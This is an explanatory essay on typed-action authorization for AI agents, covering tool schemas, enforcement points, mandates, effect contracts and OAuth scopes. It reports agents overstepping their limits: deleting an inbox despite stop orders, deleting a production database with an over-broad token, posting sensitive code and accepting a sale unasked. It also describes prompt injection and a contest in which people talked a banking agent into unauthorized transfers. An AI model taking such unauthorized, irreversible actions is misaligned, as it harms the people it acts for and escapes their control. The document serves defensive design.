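# How far typed-action authorization can govern open-ended tasks delegated to AI agents

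## What it means to authorize an agent's action by type

Typed-action authorization limits what an AI agent may do on someone's behalf. An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by sending mail, moving money, editing files or booking travel. An action goes ahead only if it matches a listed kind of operation whose details a program can check, such as "refund, at most $50, to the original payer". The program stops everything else or passes it to a person. The method comes from access control, the branch of computer security that deals with who may do what to which resource. Agents make access control harder because they work out their sequence of actions while they run, from text that mixes their instructions with whatever they have just read. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) points out that in conventional distributed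 systems, developers fix the sequence of calls in code.

An agent's principal is the person or organization it acts for. In an attack called prompt injection, someone plants text in a web page or an email to steer the agent away from the principal's instructions. An agent may also overreach, doing more than the task called for, without being attacked. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), by Zhiping Zhang and colleagues, draws on 44 real cases of agents exceeding their instructions. In one, as retold in SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), a user allowed an agent to consult a developer forum about a compilation error, and the agent posted a reply there under the user's account that included sensitive code. Reading a forum and posting to it are different operations, so a rule that allowed reading but not posting would have prevented that reply.

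The researchers built 286 test tasks from the 44 cases. SmarterArticles reports that agents running on four frontier models overreached in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. Every task tempts the agent to overreach, so this figure is a poor guide to how often it happens in ordinary use. The comparison between causes is more informative. Across 87 controlled pairs, everyday pressures such as a vague brief led to violations in 23.5% of runs, compared with 17.6% for malicious instructions.

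### How an agent acts

A language model only produces text. To act, it has to write a request in a fixed format, known as a tool call, for another program to carry out. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes a cycle in which a developer's application sends the model the conversation so far and a list of available tools. The model replies with the name of a tool and a set of arguments. The application runs the operation and sends back the result, and the cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer or stops for some other reason. Ordinary code therefore runs between the request and its effect, and it can block the request. For a few tools, including web search, that code is Anthropic's rather than the developer's, because the operation runs on Anthropic's servers and the application is usually notified only afterwards.

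Each tool comes with an action schema, a definition that gives the action's name, its fields and the values each field may take. The Model Context Protocol is an open standard through which services offer tools to models, and the first example in its *Tools* (2026) is a tool named get_weather with one required field, a location. A call names the tool and fills in the location, in this case New York. The operation that a call names is its operator, and the values it fills in are its operands. In a call to transfer $100 to Bob, the operator is "transfer" and the operands are "$100" and "Bob".

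A schema specifies the form of a call but not whether the call is allowed. A transfer tool with fields for amount and recipient accepts both $100 to Bob and $100,000 to a stranger, because both calls fit the schema. Authorization also requires a rule, which is a machine-checkable condition on the operator and operands that allows the action, denies it or sends it to a person. A typed action is an operation with a named kind and fields on which a program can test such conditions before anything runs. Developers write the rules in special-purpose policy languages or in a product's settings. The enforcement point is the place outside the model where a program applies the rules and can still stop the call. A rule that caps the total of several actions, such as spending per month, sets a cumulative limit.

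### Instructions and checks

The obvious way to limit an agent is to tell it what not to do, but an instruction in a prompt works only while it stays there and the model follows it. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on alignment at Meta, asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest which messages in her inbox it would archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. Goldman (2026) reports that the same workflow had behaved well for weeks on a test inbox. On the real one, the agent began deleting mail and continued while she typed orders to stop. Yue's explanation, which Willison (2026) reproduces, is that the real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, the step in which an agent condenses its earlier conversation to make room for more, and that her instruction was lost when this happened. This is her own diagnosis of a single incident, but the mechanism is plain enough,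 since an instruction in a prompt is text that can be lost like any other.

A check at an enforcement point needs neither of those things. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its programming agent, written instructions shape what the model tries to do, while permission rules, enforced by the software and not by the model, determine which actions are allowed. To block an action regardless of what the model decides, Anthropic directs developers to a hook, a small program that runs before the tool does.

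If a rule of this kind had held every deletion for Yue's confirmation, compaction could not have removed the rule. It is less certain that the rule would have caught these deletions. The screenshots Willison describes show the agent running commands in the manner of a shell script, with comments about clearing out everything old. A rule written for a mail tool's delete operation does not apply to a script that bypasses the tool.

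### Identity, capability and authority

Authentication establishes who is acting, and authorization determines what that party may do. A system can authenticate correctly and still have no rules for authorization. In 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for rental companies. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* relies on the account of the founder, Jer Crane. The agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system meant for testing, when it ran into a problem with its credentials. It tried to fix the problem on its own, using an access token that PocketOS had intended for a limited function. The token carried broad permissions at Railway, the company's cloud host, and one call deleted a storage volume together with the backups on it. Nothing in this account suggests that the token was invalid,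 but Railway's systems had no rule limiting it to its intended function.

The deletion also shows the difference between capability, which is what an agent can do, and authority, which is what it may do. Bucci and Lu, in *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, note that rules, professional norms and accountability keep the two apart among people. In software, somebody has to build in the separation, and without it a system acts up to the limit of what it can do. Part of their remedy is that a system declines to act by default if it cannot establish that an action is authorized. Zhou and Zhang similarly note that an agent's tool list shows what it can invoke but not what it may invoke. Crane concluded, as reported in The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’*, that "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing."

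Many services grant authority through OAuth, a standard that lets a person give an application access to an account without sharing the password. An OAuth scope is the label on that permission, such as "read mail" or "send mail". Zhou and Zhang consider such scopes coarse: if a user permits an agent to send one approved summary to Alice, and the system issues a general permission to send mail, the mail service has no basis for refusing a message to Bob. A typed rule would also check the recipient and the content, either at the mail service or before the request reaches it.

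In that example, the user gave the agent a grant, which is the part of a principal's authority that passes to an agent for a task, together with its conditions. An approval is a person's explicit confirmation of one action or of a wider grant. If a third party, such as a shop or a bank, needs to verify the grant for itself, the principal can sign a machine-readable record of it, called a mandate.

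### The rebooking request

In *Toward a Science of Intent*, a conceptual paper that reports no experiments, Armesto and Kolb (2026) consider an employee's request to an agent, "Rebook the trip because the vendor moved the meeting." The agent may act alone only if the trip is domestic, the new seat is in the same cabin and the fare difference is at most 200 (their listing gives no currency). If the trip is international, carries a visa risk or has a larger fare difference, the agent must refer the request to a person. Even within these limits, the agent may only place a hold on a fare and draft a notification by itself. It needs approval to buy the ticket.

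Suppose the agent finds a later flight and proposes a hold with the operands Chicago to Denver, economy, and $140 above the old fare. A program looks up the two airports, compares the cabin with the one on the booking, checks that $140 is within the $200 limit, and allows the hold. If the fare difference were $260, it would send the call to a person. None of this requires judgement, provided the program gets its facts from a source other than the model. If the model supplies the fare difference, the check is only as reliable as that number. That is one reason to require, as Armesto and Kolb do, the current booking record and airline inventory data less than 15 minutes old.

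The wording of the request also leaves the operation unspecified. In Armesto and Kolb's notation, an action has six parts: an operation, the object it applies to, its content, the acting role, the tool and the time. In their example, "notify the customer" may mean drafting a message, sending it, logging it or asking someone to approve it. The text could be the same in all four cases. The grant for the rebooking covers drafting the message.

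None of the three conditions involves the meeting. A domestic economy flight at $140 extra satisfies them even if it lands after the meeting has started, or if the agent has picked the wrong one of two upcoming trips. Armesto and Kolb address part of this problem elsewhere in their specification, by requiring that the new arrival come before the meeting starts and that the agent ask if the start time is missing. This turns one more part of the request into a comparison between fields. Other parts are harder to convert. The traveller might rather fly the night before, or join by video now that the meeting falls on a Friday, and neither preference can be determined from what she typed. Armesto and Kolb call such unsettled points closure gaps.

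### Typed actions and specified tasks

Whether each action an agent might take has a type, with fields that a program can check, is a separate question from whether the task determines which of those actions are right. A task is open-ended when the principal has not fully specified the permitted steps or the standard of success at the time of delegating it. A task can be open-ended even if all the tools the agent uses are precisely typed.

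Selling a used keyboard is an example of an open task with typed actions. In September 2026, Meta's Muse agent accepted a $600 offer for tech reviewer Matt Robb's keyboard and gave the buyer his pickup address. Mint's *From OpenAI to Meta Muse, AI agents are making decisions without humans* reports that Robb had set the permission to "Always" but thought Muse would still ask him about offers. Accepting an offer has an item, a buyer and a price in dollars, and a program could easily have compared the price with a minimum. But the permission didn't specify which offers were good enough or how long to wait for a better one. Meta said it would make the permission prompt clearer, which may prevent similar misunderstandings but would not determine what price to accept.

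Conversely, a task can be well specified while the action's type fails to distinguish reading data from deleting it, if the tool is badly chosen. Suppose someone asks an agent how many bookings customers cancelled last month. The task has one right answer, and the agent only needs to read the database. But its tool might resemble execute_sql, an example in the Model Context Protocol specification whose two required fields are a region and a free-text query. A query that counts rows and a query that deletes them both fit this schema. A rule based on the operator and the region would treat them alike, and a program would have to interpret the query itself to tell them apart.

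Sorting actions by type does not settle whether an action serves the task either. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants supervised an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions. Eleven served the day's stated goals and seven were overreach. Every access to private data was overreach, but spending money, sending or publishing information, and deleting things each included some actions that the goals required and some that went beyond them. A rule that allowed or refused any of these three categories entirely would therefore sometimes have been wrong. Because the researchers wrote the script, its proportions are not evidence about real working days. Rules on amounts and recipients might well separate more of the actions than rules on categories do, but a purchase that the principal needs and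 one she would object to can have the same operator and the same price.

Open-ended tasks are also much of what people want agents for. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a guide for companies, proposes that an agent is the right tool when the company can define success without specifying every step. If every step is already scripted, the guide classes the workflow as automation. Typed authorization can still apply to open-ended tasks, because a list of permitted actions need not specify which ones to take or in what order. The rebooking grant, for example, lets the agent choose the flight but limits what it can spend. For actions that no rule covers, a principal can rely on a person's approval or on an action classifier, a model that judges whether a proposed action is acceptable. How much of an open-ended task can typed rules govern before the principal needs such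 judgement?

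## Which actions can be given a type, an amount and a category

That depends partly on the actions the task involves. A refund suits a typed rule well, and a contract negotiation suits one badly. Four tests account for most of the difference:

- The operation's name and fields determine its effect.
- A program can check the facts that matter.
- Every route to the effect passes through the enforcement point.
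- If the rule caps an amount, that amount rises and falls with the harm.

### From the call to its effect

A tool that only transfers a cryptocurrency does much the same thing each time an agent calls it, but a tool that clicks a mouse may close a window or place an order by clicking the same point on the screen. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) calls the first kind of tool narrow-purpose and the second general-purpose, and classifies 177,436 public tools built for the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Between November 2024 and February 2026, tools that change something outside the model grew from 27% to 65% of usage, mainly because of general-purpose tools for operating a computer or a browser, whose names and fields reveal little about their effects. Stein estimates usage from downloads, which do not show how often agents called a tool.

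Narrow tools can be ambiguous too. In a case from *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026), an agent asks GitHub's MCP server to create a repository and gives only a name. Version 1.3.0 of the server creates a public repository, and version 1.4.0 creates a private one. Both versions create a private repository if the call asks for one, so a rule that requires the agent to specify whether the repository is private removes the ambiguity.

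The opposite problem is that one effect can be written in several ways. *Faramesh* (2026), which describes a control layer for agents, notes that the same intended refund can reach the checker as differently written calls. One call might give the amount in dollars and another in cents. The layer converts each call to a standard form before applying any rule, so that a limit of 50 always means the same amount.

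### Facts a program can check

The fact that decides whether an action is allowed is often missing from the call. *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026) records a test in which an airline customer wanted to cancel a flight only if it was refundable, and cited an approval from an earlier support representative. The call to cancel identified only the reservation. The airline's policy did not allow the cancellation, because the booking was an uninsured economy ticket more than 24 hours old, the airline had not cancelled the flight, and the customer's reason was a change of plans. An agent without the paper's added checks treated the booking as less than 24 hours old. The customer approved the cancellation, expecting a full refund, and the agent cancelled the booking.

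A program could have checked all of those facts by looking up the booking, so cancellation passes the test, provided the enforcement point can read the airline's records. An email passes only in part. A program can compare the recipient with a list, but someone or something has to read the message to tell whether it gives away confidential plans.

### Routes around the check

A rule on an agent's Google Drive tool covers only one of the ways the agent might reach a user's Drive. Stein points out that ChatGPT can also reach it through a browser, if it has the login, or by running code, if it has an access token. Security engineers use the term "complete mediation" for the requirement that every protected operation be checked. Zhou and Zhang survey several systems that try to meet this requirement by placing the check closer to the effect. One of them, ceLLMate, intercepts the web requests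 a browser sends and links an action such as a purchase to the requests that carry it out.

Whether an action passes this test depends on the deployment. An agent that can run shell commands may bypass a rule on a delete tool, as the deletions in Yue's inbox suggest. A company can therefore make some actions governable by taking tools away from the agent.

A company also has to make sure that a check exists. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, call a tool destructive if some call to it can irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. From a sample of 1,000 code repositories in the official MCP registry, they estimate that 90% of destructive tools have no confirmation step on the server's side (95% confidence interval 82 to 95). The application that runs the agent could ask for confirmation instead, but 32 of the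 41 open-source applications and developer toolkits they examined had no approval step by default. These figures do not measure how many applications lack typed rules, because an application can apply such rules without asking anyone. But they suggest that a company should not count on someone else's software to stop a call.

### Why a money cap misses free actions

If a shop refunds $50 by mistake, it has lost about $50, and a cap on the amount limits the loss. For other actions, the price is a less accurate measure of the harm. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a flight for 900 euros and a hotel for 700, then has to abandon the trip. The prices are similar, but the agent can cancel the hotel at little cost, while the flight is non-refundable and the whole fare is lost.

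A spending cap does not restrict free actions. The cap requires that price ≤ limit, and an action with a price of zero, such as deleting a file, meets that condition at any limit, including zero. Ting Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* uses a scripted day of agent actions, seven of which are overreaching. Only two of the seven had a stated price, $12 for travel insurance and $25 for an airport lounge pass. A cap of zero would have stopped those two, but not the permanent deletion of an old work timesheet or a public post that the user was travelling.

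Free actions can also be the hardest to take back. Trofimov and Novikov describe an agent that sends a supplier an offer and withdraws it after the supplier has acted on it. The withdrawal cancels the offer but does not undo what the supplier did in response. Disclosure is similar because, as Zhou and Zhang note, revoking access cannot recall information that a recipient already has.

A rule can cap something other than money, such as the number of files an agent deletes or the number of people it writes to. Such a cap limits how far a mistake spreads, but it doesn't measure the harm, since one file may be the only copy of a contract and a thousand others may be temporary. A single "reversible" field in the schema is not enough either. Trofimov and Novikov distinguish five properties of an operation, including whether another operation can undo it, whether repeating it has a further effect,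 and when its effect becomes visible to others. For example, deleting a file a second time has no further effect, but paying an invoice a second time takes the money again.

A provisional version of the action helps more, where a service offers one. A price quote lets the agent learn the cost without committing to anything, and a hold that expires by itself can take the place of a purchase. This is why the rebooking grant described earlier can let the agent place a hold but not buy the ticket. Negotiation has no equivalent, because the agent cannot learn how the other side will respond to an offer without making one.

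### Eight actions compared

The answers below assume that the enforcement point can consult the relevant records, such as orders and bookings.

| Action | Do name and fields fix the effect? | Can a program check what matters? | Does every route pass the check? | Does the amount track the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund to the original payer | Yes | Yes | Yes, if one payment service issues all refunds | Largely |
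| Fare hold | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the agent has no other way to book | Little harm to track; the hold expires |
| Cancelling a booking | Yes | Yes | Yes, if only the booking tool can cancel | Partly; the fare does not measure a missed trip |
| Deleting a file | Mostly; a backup may make it reversible | The location, but not the value of the contents | No, if the agent also has a shell | No |
| Sending an email | Delivery, but not what the reader does next | The recipient, but little of the content | No, if the agent can open the mailbox in a browser | No |
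| Running a shell command | No | Only for a few fixed commands | No; one command can start others | No |
| Negotiating a contract | No; each step depends on the reply | Price and dates, but few other clauses | Rarely; offers can go by mail, chat or phone | Only for the price |
| Changing code | No; the effect comes when the program runs | Which files changed and whether tests pass | Yes, if every release goes through one gate | No; one line can do more damage than a thousand |

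Several of the weaker rows include a step that a rule can govern well. A company may be unable to write a rule for negotiating, but it can bar the agent from signing a contract, or let it sign only a version that a named person has approved. It can also let an agent edit code freely in a test copy and put a rule on releasing that code to customers. Both rules apply when the work takes effect, and other checks are needed for its quality.

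Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, doubt that anyone can list all the operations an agent should be allowed, because agents come up with actions that nobody anticipated. They would rather limit the resources an agent can reach, reusing the access rules an organization already has for its staff. This is an improvement for the file deletion in the table, since a rule about folders protects the contract without anyone having to judge its importance. But operations still matter, because an assistant that inherits all of its user's permissions can delete any document she can. Ibrahim and Li's own example of a scope, an agent that may edit proposals but not budgets, specifies an operation as well as a resource.

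### Sorting tools into categories

Few people could write a separate rule for every tool an agent might find. A category lets one rule, such as "never delete anything", cover a mail tool, a file tool and a database tool. Someone then has to decide which tools belong in the category.

The makers of the tools could classify the actions. MCP lets a server attach optional labels to each tool, including one for whether the tool is destructive. Trofimov and Novikov collected the labels of 98,291 tools on servers reachable through the official registry. The destructive label is meaningful only for tools that are not read-only, and just 12.9% of the tools had a meaningful one. Only 3.1% were labelled destructive.

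MCP treats unlabelled tools as destructive by default, so a cautious application could ask the user before running any tool that its maker has not labelled harmless. Yao and colleagues calculate the effect of this policy across pairings of sampled tools and applications. The share of pairings in which a destructive tool runs without approval would fall from 60.7% to 5.4%. The remaining 5.4% involve destructive tools labelled read-only or non-destructive. For harmless tools that an automatic filter had flagged as suspicious, the share of pairings in which the application asks the user would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. To guard against false labels, MCP's specification requires applications to distrust labels unless they trust the server.

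Yan instead tests whether a language model can assign the categories. The model reads a tool's name, description and input schema, and labels the tool in three ways. The action type records what the tool can do, such as read, delete, send or spend, and a tool may have several. Data sensitivity records whether it handles health, financial, location or similar data. Externality records whether it affects anything beyond the user's environment. Separating these labels matters for an action like reading a bank record, which is only a read but involves sensitive data.

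Yan collected 538 tools from 36 MCP servers and chose 120 for evaluation, deliberately including ambiguous and high-stakes ones. Three people independently labelled all 120. Their agreement was high, at 0.88 for action types and 0.89 for the other two respects (1 is perfect agreement), so people can apply the categories consistently. Yan used 20 of the tools to refine the model's instructions and tested the model on the other 100. Its full set of action labels matched the human set for 69.0% of those tools, and it got the main action right for 90.0%.

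The gap between those two figures matters for safety because the 90.0% allows for missing or extra secondary labels. An extra label leads to an unnecessary question or a blocked call, but if a tool that mainly reads files can also send them and has no "send" label, a rule against sending never applies to it.

Yan also compared the model with three simpler methods, on all 120 tools:

| Method | Full set of labels correct | Main action correct |
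|---|---|---|
| Language model with category definitions | 72.5% | 90.0% |
| Matching action words in the name or description | 43.3% | 78.3% |
| Broad scopes (read, write, admin), as in OAuth | 16.7% | 75.8% |
| Copying the labels of the most similar tool | 43.3% | 45.8% |

The language model's first figure is higher here than on the unseen tools because the 120 tools include the 20 used to refine its instructions. The main-action measure is lenient, as the row for broad scopes shows. A scope such as "write" expands into several action labels, so it usually includes the right one along with wrong ones.

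To see what the errors would do in practice, Yan simulated a "never" rule for each type of action. The model failed to stop 14% of the tools that belonged to the forbidden type and stopped 4% of those that did not. If a user forbade deletion, roughly one deleting tool in seven might get through, although an ordinary collection of tools would probably be easier to label than this one. Referring the model's low-confidence answers to the user reduced the misses to 11% and raised the unnecessary interruptions to 7%. It did not help more because only 3 of the 120 tools fell below the confidence threshold.

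The model also labeled some tools inconsistently. When Yan had it label ten difficult tools ten times each, the action labels for five of them varied between runs, while the labels for ten clear tools never changed. Yan's software labels each tool on first finding it and stores the result, so a difficult tool's stored label depends partly on chance. Yan did not test descriptions written to deceive the model, and concludes that the model is not reliable enough to be a security boundary by itself.

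### What a tool's description leaves out

Even a perfect score in this test would leave a problem, because the model labels each tool without using the arguments of individual calls. A file-sharing tool gets the same labels whether the agent shares a lunch menu with a colleague or makes a payroll file public. To distinguish those calls, a rule has to check the recipient and the file, which requires the typed fields that the category was meant to spare the user.

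The human labels have the same limitation. Yan's annotators worked from the name, description and schema, without running the tools or reading their code, so the scores measure how well the model reads a description, whether or not the description is true. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to compare descriptions with code for 17,030 tools and found mismatches in 1,907 (11.2%). On 400 real examples, 96.0% of the mismatches that language model reported were genuine, and it found 97.5% of those that existed.

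Some of the mismatches would defeat a category rule. One tool is described as converting a "local" PDF file to text, but its code uploads the file to an outside service. Anyone labelling it from the description would class it as local processing, so a rule against sending private files out would not apply. Another tool submits orders to a cryptocurrency exchange. Its description mentions a prompt for the user's explicit approval, but its code places the order without one.

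### Effect contracts

Zhou and Zhang propose, as a direction for research, that each tool operation should come with an effect contract. The contract would list the resources the operation may access, the data it may send and to whom, and the changes it may make in other systems. Before a call runs, the enforcement point would compare these effects with those the grant permits. An accurate contract for the PDF converter would include the upload, so a program could refuse the call without reading the code.

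How much protection this gives depends on how complete the contract is. Let T be the effects a call can really have, L the effects its contract lists, and P the effects the grant permits. The principal wants every effect in T to be in P, but the program can compare only L with P. The comparison is enough if the contract leaves nothing out:

T ⊆ L and L ⊆ P together imply T ⊆ P.

If the contract lists an effect that the tool cannot produce, L may go beyond P when T does not, and the program blocks permitted work. If the contract omits an effect, the call may pass the comparison even though it does something the principal never allowed. Shi and colleagues call real effects missing from the declared ones undeclared side effects. These made up about a quarter of the mismatches they found, affecting some 470 tools, or just under 3% of those they compared. Nobody wrote those descriptions as contracts,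 so the figure is only a rough guide to how often developers would omit effects from a contract.

A contract can also take account of a call's arguments, which a label for the whole tool cannot. In AC4A, one of the systems that Zhou and Zhang survey, the application supplies a function that uses a call's operation and arguments to determine which permissions the call requires. Sharing a file with a colleague and publishing it could then count as different effects, even if the same tool does both.

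No single source of information is enough to produce these contracts. Zhou and Zhang suggest combining analysis of the code, records of the tool's earlier runs, and the developer's account. For a service whose code is secret, they add trial runs in an isolated environment and monitoring of the data that leaves it. The contract should mark any effects that remain uncertain.

Contracts also go out of date. A tool can start forwarding data to another company without any change to its name or fields, which makes its old contract false. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* gives an example with DBHub, a database server for agents. Version 0.22.2 accepted a call that changed data even in read-only mode, and version 0.22.6 refuses that call. A contract written for the newer version would be wrong for anyone still running the older one, or returning to it after a failed update.

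Version numbers do not always reveal such changes. *ProbeID* (2026) repeatedly sent the same requests to 16 servers over 77 days and found that seven tools had changed their behaviour while every recorded server version stayed the same. A changed response does not necessarily mean a new effect on the world, but a program that rechecked contracts only after a version change would have missed all seven. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) notes that the official registry keeps no versions of tool definitions, so it cannot be used to detect these changes either.

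An update to a tool can also widen what an agent may do without breaking existing calls. *SchemaCaps* (2026) examined 580 changes to tools' input schemas that left all earlier calls valid, and classed 14.5% of them as giving the agent more authority. For example, one server for controlling mobile devices added two arguments for local file paths to 37 of its tools. Two software packages account for 62 of these 84 changes, so the rate may be quite different elsewhere. A rule that allows a tool by name would accept the new arguments, while a rule that lists the permitted fields would block calls that use them until someone reviews the change.

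Contracts are easiest to keep accurate when one organization builds both the agent and the tools. Trofimov and Novikov observe that such an organization can declare what each operation does as it builds the operation. A shop that wrote its own refund tool can update the contract in the same release as the code. If the shop uses another company's tool instead, it knows only what the shared interface exposes, and MCP's current labels can't express most of what an effect contract would contain.

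## How a typed rule is written and checked

An effect contract lists what a tool can do. To authorize a call, a program also needs a record of what the principal allows. In *Mandato*, Racioppi (2026) proposes a format for this record, called a mandate, which the principal signs. A proxy, a program between the agent and its tools, checks every call against the mandate. Racioppi is still building the system and reports no test results, but the definitions are exact enough to work through by hand.

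A mandate identifies the principal and the agent, gives the period in which it is valid, and lists what the agent may do. Racioppi calls each item on the list a grant. An item covers only one tool or family of tools, though, and a task may need several, so "entry" is a better name for it here. Each entry has four parts:

- the tool, for example one that issues refunds;
- constraints on the tool's fields, for example an amount between 0 and 50;
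- an oversight class, which is "auto" if a matching call may run at once, "confirm" if a person must approve it first, and "forbid" if the proxy must block it;
- an optional quota, for example a ceiling on the total paid while the mandate is valid.

### Why the constraint language is small

Racioppi allows five kinds of constraint. A constraint can require a field to equal a given value, belong to a list, fall within a numeric range, begin with a given string, or simply be present or absent. All the constraints in an entry must hold, so a principal who wants to allow either of two combinations has to write two entries.

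Someone writing a mandate can't add tests of their own, because an arbitrary program might never finish and could leave the agent waiting forever. Each of the five tests takes a short, predictable time. Racioppi also wants every test to have a one-line explanation, so that auditors don't have to study a rule as if it were software.

A small language also makes mandates comparable. *Mandato* lets an agent pass part of its authority to a second agent, as long as the second mandate is no wider than the first. A program can easily check that the range 0 to 100 lies inside the range 0 to 200, but if mandates could be arbitrary programs, no program could make that comparison for every pair.

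The restriction excludes even some simple rules, such as "refund, at most $50, to the original payer". A constraint can check the $50 limit as a range, but it can't check that the recipient is the original payer. That depends on who paid for the order, and each of Racioppi's constraints tests a single field of the call without consulting the order. The shop could change the tool to take only an order number and an amount and always refund the card that paid, and then it would need no rule about the recipient. Racioppi plans to count how many of the first customers' requirements fit the language without exceptions, which should show how often this kind of redesign is necessary.

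### From a call to a decision

When a call arrives, the proxy checks the mandate's signature, its dates and any conditions on the surroundings, such as the time of day. It then looks for matching entries. An entry matches if it names the tool, all its constraints hold and its quota has not run out. The decision function has three possible results:

- PERMIT, if a matching entry has the class auto;
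- ESCALATE, which sends the call to a person, if a matching entry has the class confirm;
- DENY in all other cases.

This decision does not use a language model. The result is DENY if the tool is unknown, the mandate has expired or the proxy cannot verify the signature.

As printed, the function checks for an auto entry first, so a forbid entry can't override it. Suppose one entry, with the class auto, allows transfers of up to $100, and another forbids all transfers to Bob. A transfer of $50 to Bob matches both, and the function returns PERMIT. Forbid entries never change the outcome, because the proxy already denies any call that matches no entry. Testing for forbid first, then confirm, then auto would fix this. *Agentao* (2026) describes software for running agents, which has a similar three-way function (allow, prompt or deny) with a more careful order. Some safety checks come before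 the ordinary rules, and a broad permission is not supposed to override a restriction that applies to one task.

### Three proposals for the same trip

Armesto and Kolb's rebooking grant uses four entries for a tool that places holds on fares. One entry has the class `auto` and covers domestic flights in the same cabin with a fare difference of at most $200. The other three have the class `confirm` and cover international flights, fare differences above $200, and trips with a visa risk. The table shows the outcomes for three same-cabin proposals with no visa risk.

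| Proposal | Does the auto entry match? | Does a confirm entry match? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic, $180 more | Yes | No | PERMIT: the agent places the hold |
| Domestic, $230 more | No, the fare difference is too large | Yes, the one for differences above $200 | ESCALATE |
| International, $50 more | No, the route is not domestic | Yes, the one for international flights | ESCALATE |

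The international flight adds less to the fare than the first domestic one, but it still goes to a person because a low price cannot make up for a failed condition. Without the confirm entries, the proxy would deny the second and third proposals, and nobody would hear about a flight that the employer might have approved.

Writing the grant out also exposes two problems in Armesto and Kolb's conditions. A domestic flight with a visa risk satisfies both the condition for acting alone and the condition for asking. *Mandato*'s function would permit the hold, while a function that checked the condition for asking first would refer it to a person. A domestic seat in a higher cabin, at $100 more, satisfies neither condition, so the proxy would deny it. Elsewhere in their specification, Armesto and Kolb require the same cabin "unless approved", so they probably want the agent to ask, which requires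 a fifth entry.

All these decisions depend on the fare difference being right, but Racioppi's constraints test only the values the agent puts in the call. The company could have the tool accept only an airline's offer number, and have a program look up the route and price before the check.

The looked-up price may be slightly wrong or out of date. *CAGE* (2026) proposes allowing an action only if it would be acceptable for every value the true record could plausibly have. For the fare, this means d + e ≤ 200, where d is the quoted difference and e is the largest likely error. If the true difference could be $25 higher than the quoted $180, the flight fails, because 180 + 25 = 205. The margin blocks some holds that would have been fine, and it does not protect against a compromised booking service or an error larger than e.

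### What a check can guarantee

Racioppi defines how to reach a decision. Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, concentrates on the properties that the decision should have, and writes the check as a function:

authorize(call, passport, policy) → (decision, log entry)

The passport is a signed record of the agent's identity, the kinds of action it may take and its limits, and it serves much the same purpose as a mandate. The policy holds the rules for one kind of action. Uchibeke's example policy for refunds requires an amount, a currency and a reason code. It denies the refund if the amount exceeds the limit in the passport or if the passport doesn't list the currency or reason. The same refund policy can therefore serve two agents with different limits, such as $50 and $500.

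The function must satisfy five properties. The first is that the same inputs always give the same decision. An attacker may persuade the model to propose a bad transfer, but this does not affect a program that compares the amount with a limit. The second is completeness, meaning that every valid combination of inputs produces a decision.

The third is denial on failure. If the passport has expired or the program can't find the policy, the call does not run. Saha (2026), in *The Agent Action Decision Protocol (AADP)*, applies the same principle to calls that the program cannot read. The document is one person's proposal, with no official standing, to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's standards. Saha adds that a checking program that cannot reach its own records should not report an ordinary denial, because people would mistake the breakdown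 for a decision under the rules.

The fourth property is that no call runs without an ALLOW. The function can't ensure this alone, and Uchibeke acknowledges that the surrounding software must run the check before every call. *Mandato* gets the same result by having the tool servers accept connections only from the proxy. A company can set this up on its own servers but may not be able to on someone else's.

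The fifth is a signed log entry for every decision. In *Mandato*'s log, each entry also contains a digital fingerprint of the one before, so altering an entry later breaks the chain. An auditor can use the log to see which constraint failed or which entry allowed the call, but the log doesn't stop a bad action.

Uchibeke's published algorithm could not reproduce the rebooking grant. Its rules can only deny a call. After a call passes every rule, the program checks a single setting in the passport to determine whether to ask a person. With the setting off, the program would allow the $180 hold and deny the other two calls. With the setting on, it would still deny those two but ask a person about the $180 hold, the only one of the three that needs no approval. The reference software doesn't yet include the step that asks a person, so companies have to add it to their own applications.

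### Measurements

The check is fairly quick. Uchibeke, who founded APort, the company that runs the reference software, timed 1,000 requests in each of several configurations. The median was 53 to 54 milliseconds on the company's servers, excluding network time, and 174 milliseconds for a local version that has to start a separate process. Racioppi has only set a target, that the proxy should add no more than 5% to a tool's median running time for 95% of automatic decisions. On APort's servers, 95% of checks finished within about 63 milliseconds, which would meet that target only for tools that take 1.26 seconds or longer.

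APort also ran a public contest in which people tried to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorized transfers. Under a permissive policy, 588 of 788 attempts (74.6%) succeeded, compared with none of 879 under the strictest policy. But Uchibeke describes the strictest policy as having zero capabilities and a $0 limit, and the algorithm denies any action not among the passport's capabilities, so a result of zero was close to automatic. Elsewhere, the paper describes the same policy as allowing transfers to listed recipients within set limits, which is hard to reconcile with zero capabilities.

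The individual sessions are better evidence. In several of them, a participant convinced the model that a transfer was legitimate and urgent, the model requested it, and the program denied it because of the amount or the recipient. A more demanding test would use a policy that permits some useful transfers, and count both the bad transfers the program allows and the good ones it blocks.

### Why OAuth scopes leave out the operands

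The service that receives a call often does its own check, based on an OAuth scope such as "send mail". *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a scope covers the operator and not the operands because a service defines its scopes before it knows about any particular task. A bank can ask a customer for permission to make transfers, but the scope can't limit that permission to sending $100 to Bob. She has to grant the whole permission or give up on the task.

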